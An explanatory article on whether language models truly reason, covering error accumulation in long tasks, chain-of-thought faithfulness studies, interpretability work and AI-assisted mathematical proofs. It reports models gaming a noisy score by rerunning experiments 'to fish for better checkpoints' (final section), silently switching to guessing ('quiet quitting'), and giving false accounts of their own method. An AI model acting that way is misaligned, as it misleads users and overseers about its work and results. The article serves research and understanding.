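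*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models didn't have to plan anything or remember any facts. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but without a chain of thought, even the best open model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. The models' error rate rose as they went on.

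Part of the reason was their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record, the models made more errors on later steps, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and they could also complete many more steps in a single answer. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

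*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that Apple's results came mainly from the design of the tests. One objection was that the longer solutions exceeded the models' token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens, and one for 13 disks takes 81,910, which is over the limit. Apple later dropped the sizes above 12. But models were already failing at eight disks, where the list takes only 2,550 tokens.

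Lawsen replied that models may cut their answers short even when they have room to continue. In a replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

Lawsen was right about the river crossings. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it at those sizes. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those sizes, but pointed out that this did not change their main finding, since most models failed from three pairs onwards.

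Other critics blamed the failures on the random choice of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, and it still failed at eight disks. With random choice it did slightly better, solving 18.2% at eight disks and failing at nine. This rules out random choice as the main cause. Small errors could still have accumulated, because a network can miscalculate a step even when it always picks the most probable token.

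Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials and gave no exact scores. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for this puzzle are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem. They compared this to a student using software in an integration exam. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the program as proof of reasoning, but it doesn't settle what the failure to write out the moves shows.

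### Whether executing an algorithm is a fair test of reasoning

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, or deciding what steps to take, from execution, or carrying them out. They argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it for many moves, and failed only in executing it. This explains the Tower of Hanoi results reasonably well, but it explains the river crossing results poorly, because the models went wrong there almost at once.

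The algorithms Apple supplied also left the models different kinds of work. For checker jumping, the prompt described a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still had to do the searching, so the lack of improvement on that puzzle is weak evidence about how well models carry out known steps. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determined every move, but it repeatedly calls itself on smaller stacks, so the model had to keep track of several unfinished stages at once.

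In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used a simpler method to find which disk to move at each step. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1 identifies the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers also numbered the disks in random order so that a memorized list of moves would not work. They asked two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 for the first part of the ten-disk solution, and accuracy still collapsed as the required number of moves grew.

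They attribute this to small errors in the models' attention heads. As the text gets longer, these errors add up until the model outputs a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, with c for the number of moves and r for the amount of noise,

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Suppose accuracy is 50% at 200 moves. The new formula then gives nearly 100% at 50 moves, 94% at 100 and 16% at 400, while a constant error rate would give 84%, 71% and 25%. The new formula gives a long stretch of near-perfect scores followed by a steeper fall, and it fitted the results much better. It would also help explain why Claude was nearly perfect on five disks.

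The formula's good fit supports the view that noise caused these failures, but only indirectly, because the researchers inferred the noise from scores. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted when they made the model use a single method. This exception supports part of Apple's case, because a model that changes its method with the length of a problem has not learned one general procedure, even if it gets most answers right.

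If slips in execution are the problem, checking each step should fix it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used a separate call to a model for each step, discarded suspicious answers, and took votes until one answer had a large enough lead. If every vote is independent and right 99% of the time, and there is only one wrong alternative, requiring a lead of four votes lets through about one error in 96 million moves. But the system's designers divided up the problem, so its success shows that models can execute single steps reliably but doesn't show that a model can organize a long solution alone.

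Execution alone is a poor test of whether a solver has an abstraction. A pocket calculator executes algorithms perfectly, and a mathematician who understands the Tower of Hanoi might well make a mistake in 1,023 handwritten moves. But execution is a fair test of reliability. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not one calls this reasoning. One wrong step can invalidate a long argument, so a model that cannot carry out many steps reliably is limited in what it can reason through without help.

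### Similar results with grammars

Linzen's group found a similar pattern on a task where the answer is a single word. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of made-up grammar rules and a string of symbols, and asked whether the rules could produce the string. For example, the rules "S becomes A B", "A becomes x" and "B becomes y" produce "x y" but not "y x". The grammars had up to about 500 rules of each kind, and the strings up to 50 symbols.

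Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, did little better than guessing on larger grammars. The reasoning models also used fewer tokens as the problems got harder. Where the researchers could read the chains of thought, they found models switching from a correct method to guessing. They call this "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the answer would not notice the change.

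The limit on answer length cannot explain these results, but the working may have been too long. A standard algorithm for this task needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, that is about 62 million steps, far more than any of these models could write out. Guessing may therefore have been the best option on the hardest items, though a model should still report that it is guessing. Because effort dropped, a wrong answer on a hard problem doesn't show what the model could have done by continuing with the correct method.

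### Results from 2026

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". He gave no figures, but said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on those models. Kambhampati, by contrast, thinks Apple exposed a limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow, which newer models have raised.

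Related tests partly support each view. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that an updated DeepSeek-R1 erred less than 1% of the time on chains of equivalences, though more often as the chains got longer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) has the most informative results because it includes a model newer than GPT-5.5.

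The task is to work out a hidden rule one term at a time. Each example is a row of zeros and ones with a label, also 0 or 1. Each term of the rule checks whether three particular digits in the row are all 1, and other digits in the row switch terms on or off. The label is 1 if an odd number of the active terms pass their check. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples. It has to remove the effect of the known terms from every label, then find which three of 12 digits make up the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

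| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol without tools | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

So GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy still collapsed, at least on this task. These scores are consistent with Bubeck's claim if he meant only that newer models no longer cut their effort short.

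The scores with code make it hard to blame the collapse on a failure to understand the problem. With 255 known terms, about half of them active in each row, the model has to make about 4,080 checks before it can look for the next term. At 99.9% reliability per check, it would get them all right less than 2% of the time. Koplow and colleagues showed the same difficulty more directly in two small Qwen models. Once the models had written a working program, the team left it in view but stopped them from running it. Both models then did no better than guessing on the next term, much as Apple's models had gained nothing from a written algorithm.

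These results also weaken Apple's objection to tools. Shojaee and colleagues rejected programs for the Tower of Hanoi because the solution was already well known, but agreed that tools are valuable when a model has to develop the program itself. Koplow and colleagues generated their rules at random for a new kind of task, so the models probably had no complete program to copy. The models had to work out from the description how to remove the known terms and search for the next one, and they almost always did.

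## Whether the written steps produce the answer

By reading the chains of thought, Petty and colleagues found that models had switched from a correct method to guessing. This assumes that the chains of thought are what researchers call faithful, meaning that they record how the model reaches its answer. The text might help the model without recording its reasoning, or the model might reach its answer another way and write steps that make no difference. Both sides accept that reasoning models are more accurate when they write before answering, but they disagree about why.

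### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether a list of items, each a few digits long, contains three whose digits in every position add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10.

With twelve items of three digits each, networks that had to answer immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing, while networks that had a row of dots before the answer got 100%. The dots carry no information, but a transformer computes at every position, whatever token is there. At one dot it can add the first and second items, at another the first and third, and a later layer can check whether another item matches any of these sums.

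The networks learned this from training data in which half the examples spelled out the sums of pairs in a fixed order. Without those examples, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Examples in which each step depended on the result of an earlier one did not help.

In theory, the dots' usefulness is also limited. The network processes them all at once, so they provide room for calculations that can run side by side, but not for a long series in which each result feeds into the next, such as following a ball under cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Written words can support such a series because each new word becomes part of the input for the next one.

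Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from meaningless filler, but some larger models now do. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model, from 61% to 70% on a two-step task about the positions of letters. On a task that required adding two facts, 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, another open model, from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, as one would expect if the model uses it to work on the question. These gains are modest, so extra computation probably explains only part of how a chain of thought helps.

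### Search records from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State, tested whether the content of the written steps matters. The group trained networks of about 380 million weights on 500,000 mazes, each 30 by 30 cells. The training text gave each maze, then a record of the cells that A*, a standard search algorithm, had considered while solving it, then the path. In a second version, each maze kept its correct path but came with the search record of a different maze.

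| Training text | Correct paths on new mazes | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | not tested |
| Record of the same maze, then path | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Record of another maze, then path | 83.3% | 99.5% |

The networks trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, so their text cannot have described a search that found the path. Training on a mixture of correct and swapped records gave worse results than training on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the text must be consistent in form but need not be correct.

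Networks trained on the right records also sometimes wrote an invalid record before a correct path. For a second kind of maze, 81.1% of correct paths came with a valid record. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path then raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid record fell to 43.4%.

These results show that a network can benefit from written steps that are irrelevant to its problem, but not that a network trained on relevant steps ignores them. On the mazes in the table, 97.7% of the correct paths from the network trained on the right records came with a valid record. That is a close connection, since a single illegal operation makes the whole record invalid. The networks are also far smaller than commercial models and write in a fixed notation, although the group found largely similar results when it trained Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language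 model, on the same material.

### Changing one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, studied chains of thought that models had written for themselves. The team, from Northeastern University and Berkeley, slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut off the text right after it and asked for the final result. They measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer, and did so twice:

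score = ½ × (change with earlier steps intact + change with earlier steps altered)

Altering a step while the earlier steps are intact shows whether the model needs that step. Repeating the test with the earlier steps altered shows whether the step can lead to the answer when the rest of the text no longer supports that answer. If altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first test and from 0.50 to 0.20 in the second, the changes are 0.02 and 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.16.

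Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely affected Nemotron's accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

Some decorative steps looked like checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier working but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. They could sometimes make a model use such a check by adding to its internal activity a pattern derived from comparing influential steps with decorative ones.

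The score can miss steps whose effect comes later. A sentence stating which method to use may not make the answer more probable at that point, yet it may determine what the model writes next.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut chains of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They used only cases where the model had failed without the chain and become much more confident with it. Most of the gain in confidence usually came from a single sentence. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of the chain, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

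Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's text before and after the point where its answer settled. When they altered 20% of the numbers before that point, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered the later text. The model's leading answer often changed before that point. Much of the later text consisted of doubts and rechecking, which the researchers describe as having little or no influence.

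That description is slightly too strong. Altering half of the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so its lack of effect does not show that it played no part in producing the answer. The example in which a model ignored a correct check is better evidence of that.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that models are rarely committed to their wrong answers before they write anything. The reasoning model in the study was committed from the start in 12.4% of cases, and the other models in 1% to 3%. More often, the reasoning model moved gradually towards the wrong answer as it wrote. If chains of thought merely justified answers chosen in advance, models should usually be committed from the start.

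### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024) offered a broader explanation for why the words matter so little in some of these experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he argued that a language model rebuilds a plausible answer word by word from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns exactly what someone stored in it. He calls the model's process approximate retrieval. It can produce new combinations, but it doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

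If this account is right and a model relies on resemblance to familiar text, giving the objects and actions in a problem unfamiliar names should hurt its performance badly, even though the logic stays the same. GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking problems with the ordinary names, but its performance collapsed when they were renamed. Conventional planning programs, which ignore what names mean, had no difficulty with the renamed problems.

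The group revised its view because of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) describes o1 as fundamentally different from earlier language models and as a move towards "approximate reasoning". In his 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati applied a version of the retrieval hypothesis to reasoning models too. He compared their chains of thought to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory. Related words may help, but the exact words hardly matter as long as the right thing comes to mind.

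Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the idea more formally. For a task T, there may be some additional text A that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer | T and A) > P(correct answer | T)

Training would teach the model to write such text for itself, and nothing requires the text to make sense to people. This idea fits the results with the dots and the swapped search records. Kambhampati and colleagues present it as a speculative direction for research. They argue that the text need not have a meaning people can interpret, without denying that it can, and that readers should not trust an answer just because the steps before it look sensible. In a study by the same group, people who saw the text or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers.

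Newer models do much better when the names in a problem are unfamiliar. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new planning problems of eight kinds and replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The models could not use tools.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
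| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini lost only 5.7% of the problems it had solved. Its written reasoning showed it recognizing four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But it lost seven problems among the kinds it recognized and seven among those it did not, so recognition does not explain its success. (This assumes that the model wrote down what it recognized, which is the kind of literal reading that Kambhampati warns against.)

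The result counts against the version of the hypothesis he tested on GPT-4, in which success depends on familiar words. He can still argue that Gemini retrieves familiar procedures and fits them to the new names, and that it can follow only a limited number of steps, as the collapse on large puzzles suggested. But a procedure that works whatever the objects are called is an abstraction, so retrieving one would not mean that the model lacks abstract rules.

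### Summaries in place of the raw text

Bubeck rejects this line of criticism. When Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's model had used outside software to check its geometry proof, he answered that people don't use such software when they reason, and that anyone could read the model's chain of thought. But the version OpenAI had released was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with help from Codex, another of the company's models.

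OpenAI has withheld the raw chains of thought of its commercial reasoning models since releasing the first one in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic do the same. Corrêa and colleagues write that Gemini exposes its reasoning text, but they were probably reading summaries. A summary can convey the mathematical ideas behind a proof, but it is poor evidence of how the model found the proof, because rewriting can remove the repetition, dead ends and unexplained jumps that would show whether the written steps led to the result.

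Outside researchers therefore run these experiments on open models, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently, as Bubeck believes. But not everyone in the industry shares his confidence in the written steps. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning trains models to write faithful chains of thought.

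### From Dallas to Austin inside the network

A model can also take intermediate steps without writing them down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. A single unit in a language model usually has many unrelated functions, so the team built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to one concept. They traced which features strengthened which others on a given prompt, then tested this account by changing the activity of the original model.

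One prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without writing anything first. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A shortcut that did not go through Texas also contributed.

If the model used Texas as an intermediate step, changing that step should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that was not a capital.

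The model also planned ahead in some rhyming verse. After a line ending in "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". Changing those features affected how the line ended. The team found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

When asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95, but it did not get there by carrying. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

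The path for the last digit only has to cover the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the correct sum. Together they can handle sums the model has never seen, so the method is general, at least for numbers whose size it can estimate that closely. It differs from both a table of remembered sums and the procedure taught in school.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This is probably because its training text contains many explanations of carrying but none of how a transformer adds. The model learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence, and nothing in its training forced its explanation to match its method.

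Anthropic's method gave the team a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are selected successes. The method relies on an imperfect copy of the model and does not explain why the model's attention heads focus where they do. The swap from Texas to California is stronger evidence than the diagrams because it changed the original model's output. But it shows only that the model used this step on this prompt, not how often models reason this way.

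In 2026, Scalena and colleagues trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity, as it wrote a long chain of thought, whether it had no answer yet, a provisional one or its final one. Stopping the model when a probe detected a final answer cut the text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The probes do not show how the model reached that answer.

### When a false account accompanies real reasoning

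In the addition example, Claude's explanation was false, but the model had calculated the sum through intermediate results that supported the answer. An unfaithful explanation therefore does not show that the model didn't reason. People in this dispute often treat whether a model reasoned and whether it explained its reasoning accurately as one question.

People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the processes behind their own judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Someone might add 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 and subtracting 1, then later say they carried the 1 because that is how people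 usually explain addition. Their mistaken description would not show that they cannot add.

The comparison applies best to explanations that come after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it is more like working on paper, and the experiments with altered numbers show that models do use part of that working. The comparison also isn't evidence that a model reasons. That requires evidence that particular steps, written or internal, lead to the answer, such as the effect of replacing Texas with California.

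A model may write a valid argument for an answer it reached by a shortcut. Because an argument's validity doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer, mathematicians can establish that a model's proof is correct without knowing whether the text records how the model found it.

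## The unit distance problem and other new mathematics

The geometry proof that Bubeck defended answers a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* starts with nine dots. In a row with an inch between neighbours, they form eight pairs an inch apart. In a three-by-three grid they form twelve, because each of the three rows and three columns has two pairs. With n dots, a row gives n − 1 pairs and a large grid gives about 2n.

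Erdős did better by counting a longer distance on the same grid. A dot has four neighbours at distance 1, but eight others at distance √5, the ones a chess knight could jump to. Shrinking the grid until √5 becomes one unit gives each dot away from the edges eight partners one unit away. At distance √1105, it has 32. On a grid of a thousand by a thousand dots, that gives about 15.3 million pairs, compared with 2 million for immediate neighbours. 1105 works well because it is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of partners but lengthens the distance, so the grid has to grow.

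With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is about

n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. The double logarithm grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could escape this. For any fixed δ above zero, however small, every large enough set of points would have fewer than n^(1 + δ) pairs. In May 2026 OpenAI's model proved him wrong. For some fixed δ, it showed that there are arrangements, of unlimited size, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The model gave no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin showed it can be 0.014, in work that became *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

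Erdős's grid is still far better for any number of dots that a computer could store. In OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, C is about 0.69, so 0.69 / log log n falls to 0.014 only when n has about 10²¹ digits.

### A grid in many dimensions

Mathematicians describe Erdős's grid with Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each one is a dot, a steps across and b steps up. Some ordinary primes split into factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives

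(2 + i) / (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) / 5

This is a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up, with length exactly 1. The prime 13 gives another such step, 5/13 across and 12/13 up, and multiplying steps together gives more. Erdős's method therefore needs more and more primes that split. The small ones soon run out, and larger ones require a much finer grid.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Gaussian integers belong to the simplest of many number fields, which are systems with their own whole numbers and primes. In a large enough field of the right kind, an ordinary prime such as 101 splits into many factors, and each pair of factors gives more steps to choose from.

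A number in one of these larger fields corresponds to a point with f coordinates, each a position on a plane. In the fields the model chose, a step that has length 1 in one of these planes has length 1 in all of them. The construction takes a grid of such points within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane, then keeps only each point's position in one plane. Scientific American calls the result a "shadow" of the larger grid. No two points land on the same spot, and points that were one step apart in the grid are one unit apart in the plane.

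Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, show why this is enough. The number of points is at most Aᶠ and the number of pairs, up to a factor of two, is at least Bᶠ, where A and B stay the same as f grows. So

pairs ≥ n^(log B / log A)

and if B is larger than A, the exponent is above 1 and does not shrink. If A were 100 and B were 110, for example, it would be 1.02 at every size.

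The difficulty is keeping B above A. In most sequences of fields, the whole numbers become more thinly spread as the fields grow, which lowers B. A 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields in which this does not happen and 101 splits completely in every field. The model's version used several primes, but Sawin later needed only one.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

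The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people at OpenAI then improved the write-up with Codex. The company asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who knows the theory of these fields, to check it. Litt says he was soon convinced. He then published a simplified proof with eight others, including Sawin and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers. It is a few pages long and requires about as much number theory as graduate students learn in their first or second semester. Bloom, another of the nine, calls the model's original proof completely valid. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

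That settles whether the proof is valid, but it leaves open whether producing the proof was reasoning and whether the same ability carries over to fields where nobody can check an answer so conclusively.

No text contained the answer, so the model could not have recited it. If anything, its training text favoured the wrong answer, since Erdős and most experts believed the conjecture. A model that followed prevailing opinion would have tried to prove it. A sceptic can still say that the model recombined known techniques, or that it searched through so many ideas that one was bound to work.

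### Known tools in a new place

The model recombined known techniques. Alon and colleagues trace most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce the kind of numbers the proof needs, and other mathematicians had used infinite sequences of fields to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The new step was letting the fields grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane. Bubeck told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

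People had nevertheless missed the combination for decades, and Sawin gives one reason. Replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had also thought of letting the fields grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" because it requires choosing the size of the primes, the size of the region and the amount of splitting so that they all fit together. Melanie Matchett Wood, however, believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if anyone had asked them to look for one.

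Both views may be right, and neither implies that recombination isn't reasoning. Most proofs combine known results in a new order, and that order has to work. The splitting of 101 helps here only if the fields also keep their whole numbers close together, and the shadow helps only if its steps keep their length. If Kambhampati's approximate retrieval includes fitting pieces together in this way, it describes much of what mathematicians do.

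Novelty alone is also a poor test of reasoning. A student who proves an old theorem without help has reasoned, while brute-force search can produce a chess move that nobody has played before. An unpublished answer is useful evidence because it rules out recall, and a new technique would rule out a narrow kind of recombination, but neither shows what process produced it.

### How much search could explain

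According to OpenAI, the model had no added software for searching through proof strategies, but it did try many ideas. One of the first in OpenAI's rewritten summary is to take d steps of length 1 in different directions and mark every point reachable using each step at most once. Three steps give 8 points and 12 pairs, like the corners and edges of a cube pressed flat. In general there are 2ᵈ points and d × 2ᵈ⁻¹ pairs. This count grows more slowly than Erdős's, so the model drops the idea. It tries several others and gives a reason for abandoning each. Eventually it considers that the best arrangements might need coordinates from enormously complicated number fields. It treats this first as an obstacle, then as "a source of possible counterexamples".

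If those reasons determined what the model tried next, it was reasoning. But Scientific American reports that the outside experts also saw only an edited version of its working. Arul Shankar's view that the model showed some combination of good intuition and willingness to try long shots therefore rests on weaker evidence than the proof itself.

Blind trial and error is easier to rule out. Even with Sawin's improved exponent, the new arrangements overtake Erdős's formula only when they have more dots than any computer could store, and the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues improves the exponent by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Placing dots and counting pairs by computer would therefore have shown no progress. The model had to find an argument that suitable arrangements exist.

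Gowers suggests a way to think about the search that remains. He measures a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, roughly as

2ᵏ + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then takes. Someone without a 10-bit hint can try all 1,024 possibilities, but someone without a 50-bit hint would have to try about 10¹⁵. For the unit distance problem, one hint is to look for a counterexample, which takes a single bit, though a surprising one. Another, which Sawin suggested, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the full list is fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, on how many different distances a set of points must have, would need a much longer one.

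On this account, a system with wide knowledge and great patience can manage without short hints but still needs long ones. Gowers admits that he is speculating wildly, and nobody has measured k for either proof. He also expects that models will soon solve many problems that are harder to explain away.

OpenAI gave the model a collection of problems that included the unit distance problem, and Wood points out that the published success does not show how often models claim proofs that turn out to be wrong. A high failure rate would be a reason to doubt the next proof. But this proof would still not be a lucky guess, because even if the model chose the right direction by luck, it had to carry out a long argument correctly.

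### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Olympiad problems are new to the contestants, but their setters already know a solution. The unit distance result came ten months later, and results on harder problems, which Gowers had expected, soon followed.

By July 2026, mathematicians using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

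In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. It also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

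OpenAI followed in October with a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving a large family of problems with no known fast solution. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question about prime numbers, was also proved with the help of AI.

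Moshkovitz's remark matters most for the charge that models only rearrange techniques people have already worked out. In May, Scientific American could still write that genuinely new ideas were beyond the reach of language models, and Bubeck's own description of the unit distance proof was consistent with that. An expert's judgement that a construction is new is not a measurement, and even a new construction uses older mathematics. But a sceptic who accepts that judgement can no longer make the charge.

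### Research without a proof checker

Kambhampati offers a different explanation for progress in mathematics and programming, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks a model can improve without learning a general reasoning process from these rewards. It can absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to put together a plausible result, which something else then verifies.

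By Bubeck's account, the model finished the unit distance proof without correction from any outside check, and people verified it afterward. Training on checkable answers may well explain how the model learned to write such a proof. That doesn't show that the ability is imitation, since students also learn to reason by practicing with an answer key. Kambhampati's account suggests that models should do worse where success is harder to verify, and the research group Epoch AI has published evidence on this.

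In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none of that improvement.

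Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments so that a useless method would look better by chance. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The task gave the models feedback through a numerical score, but a noisy score can reward luck, whereas repeating an invalid proof never makes it valid.

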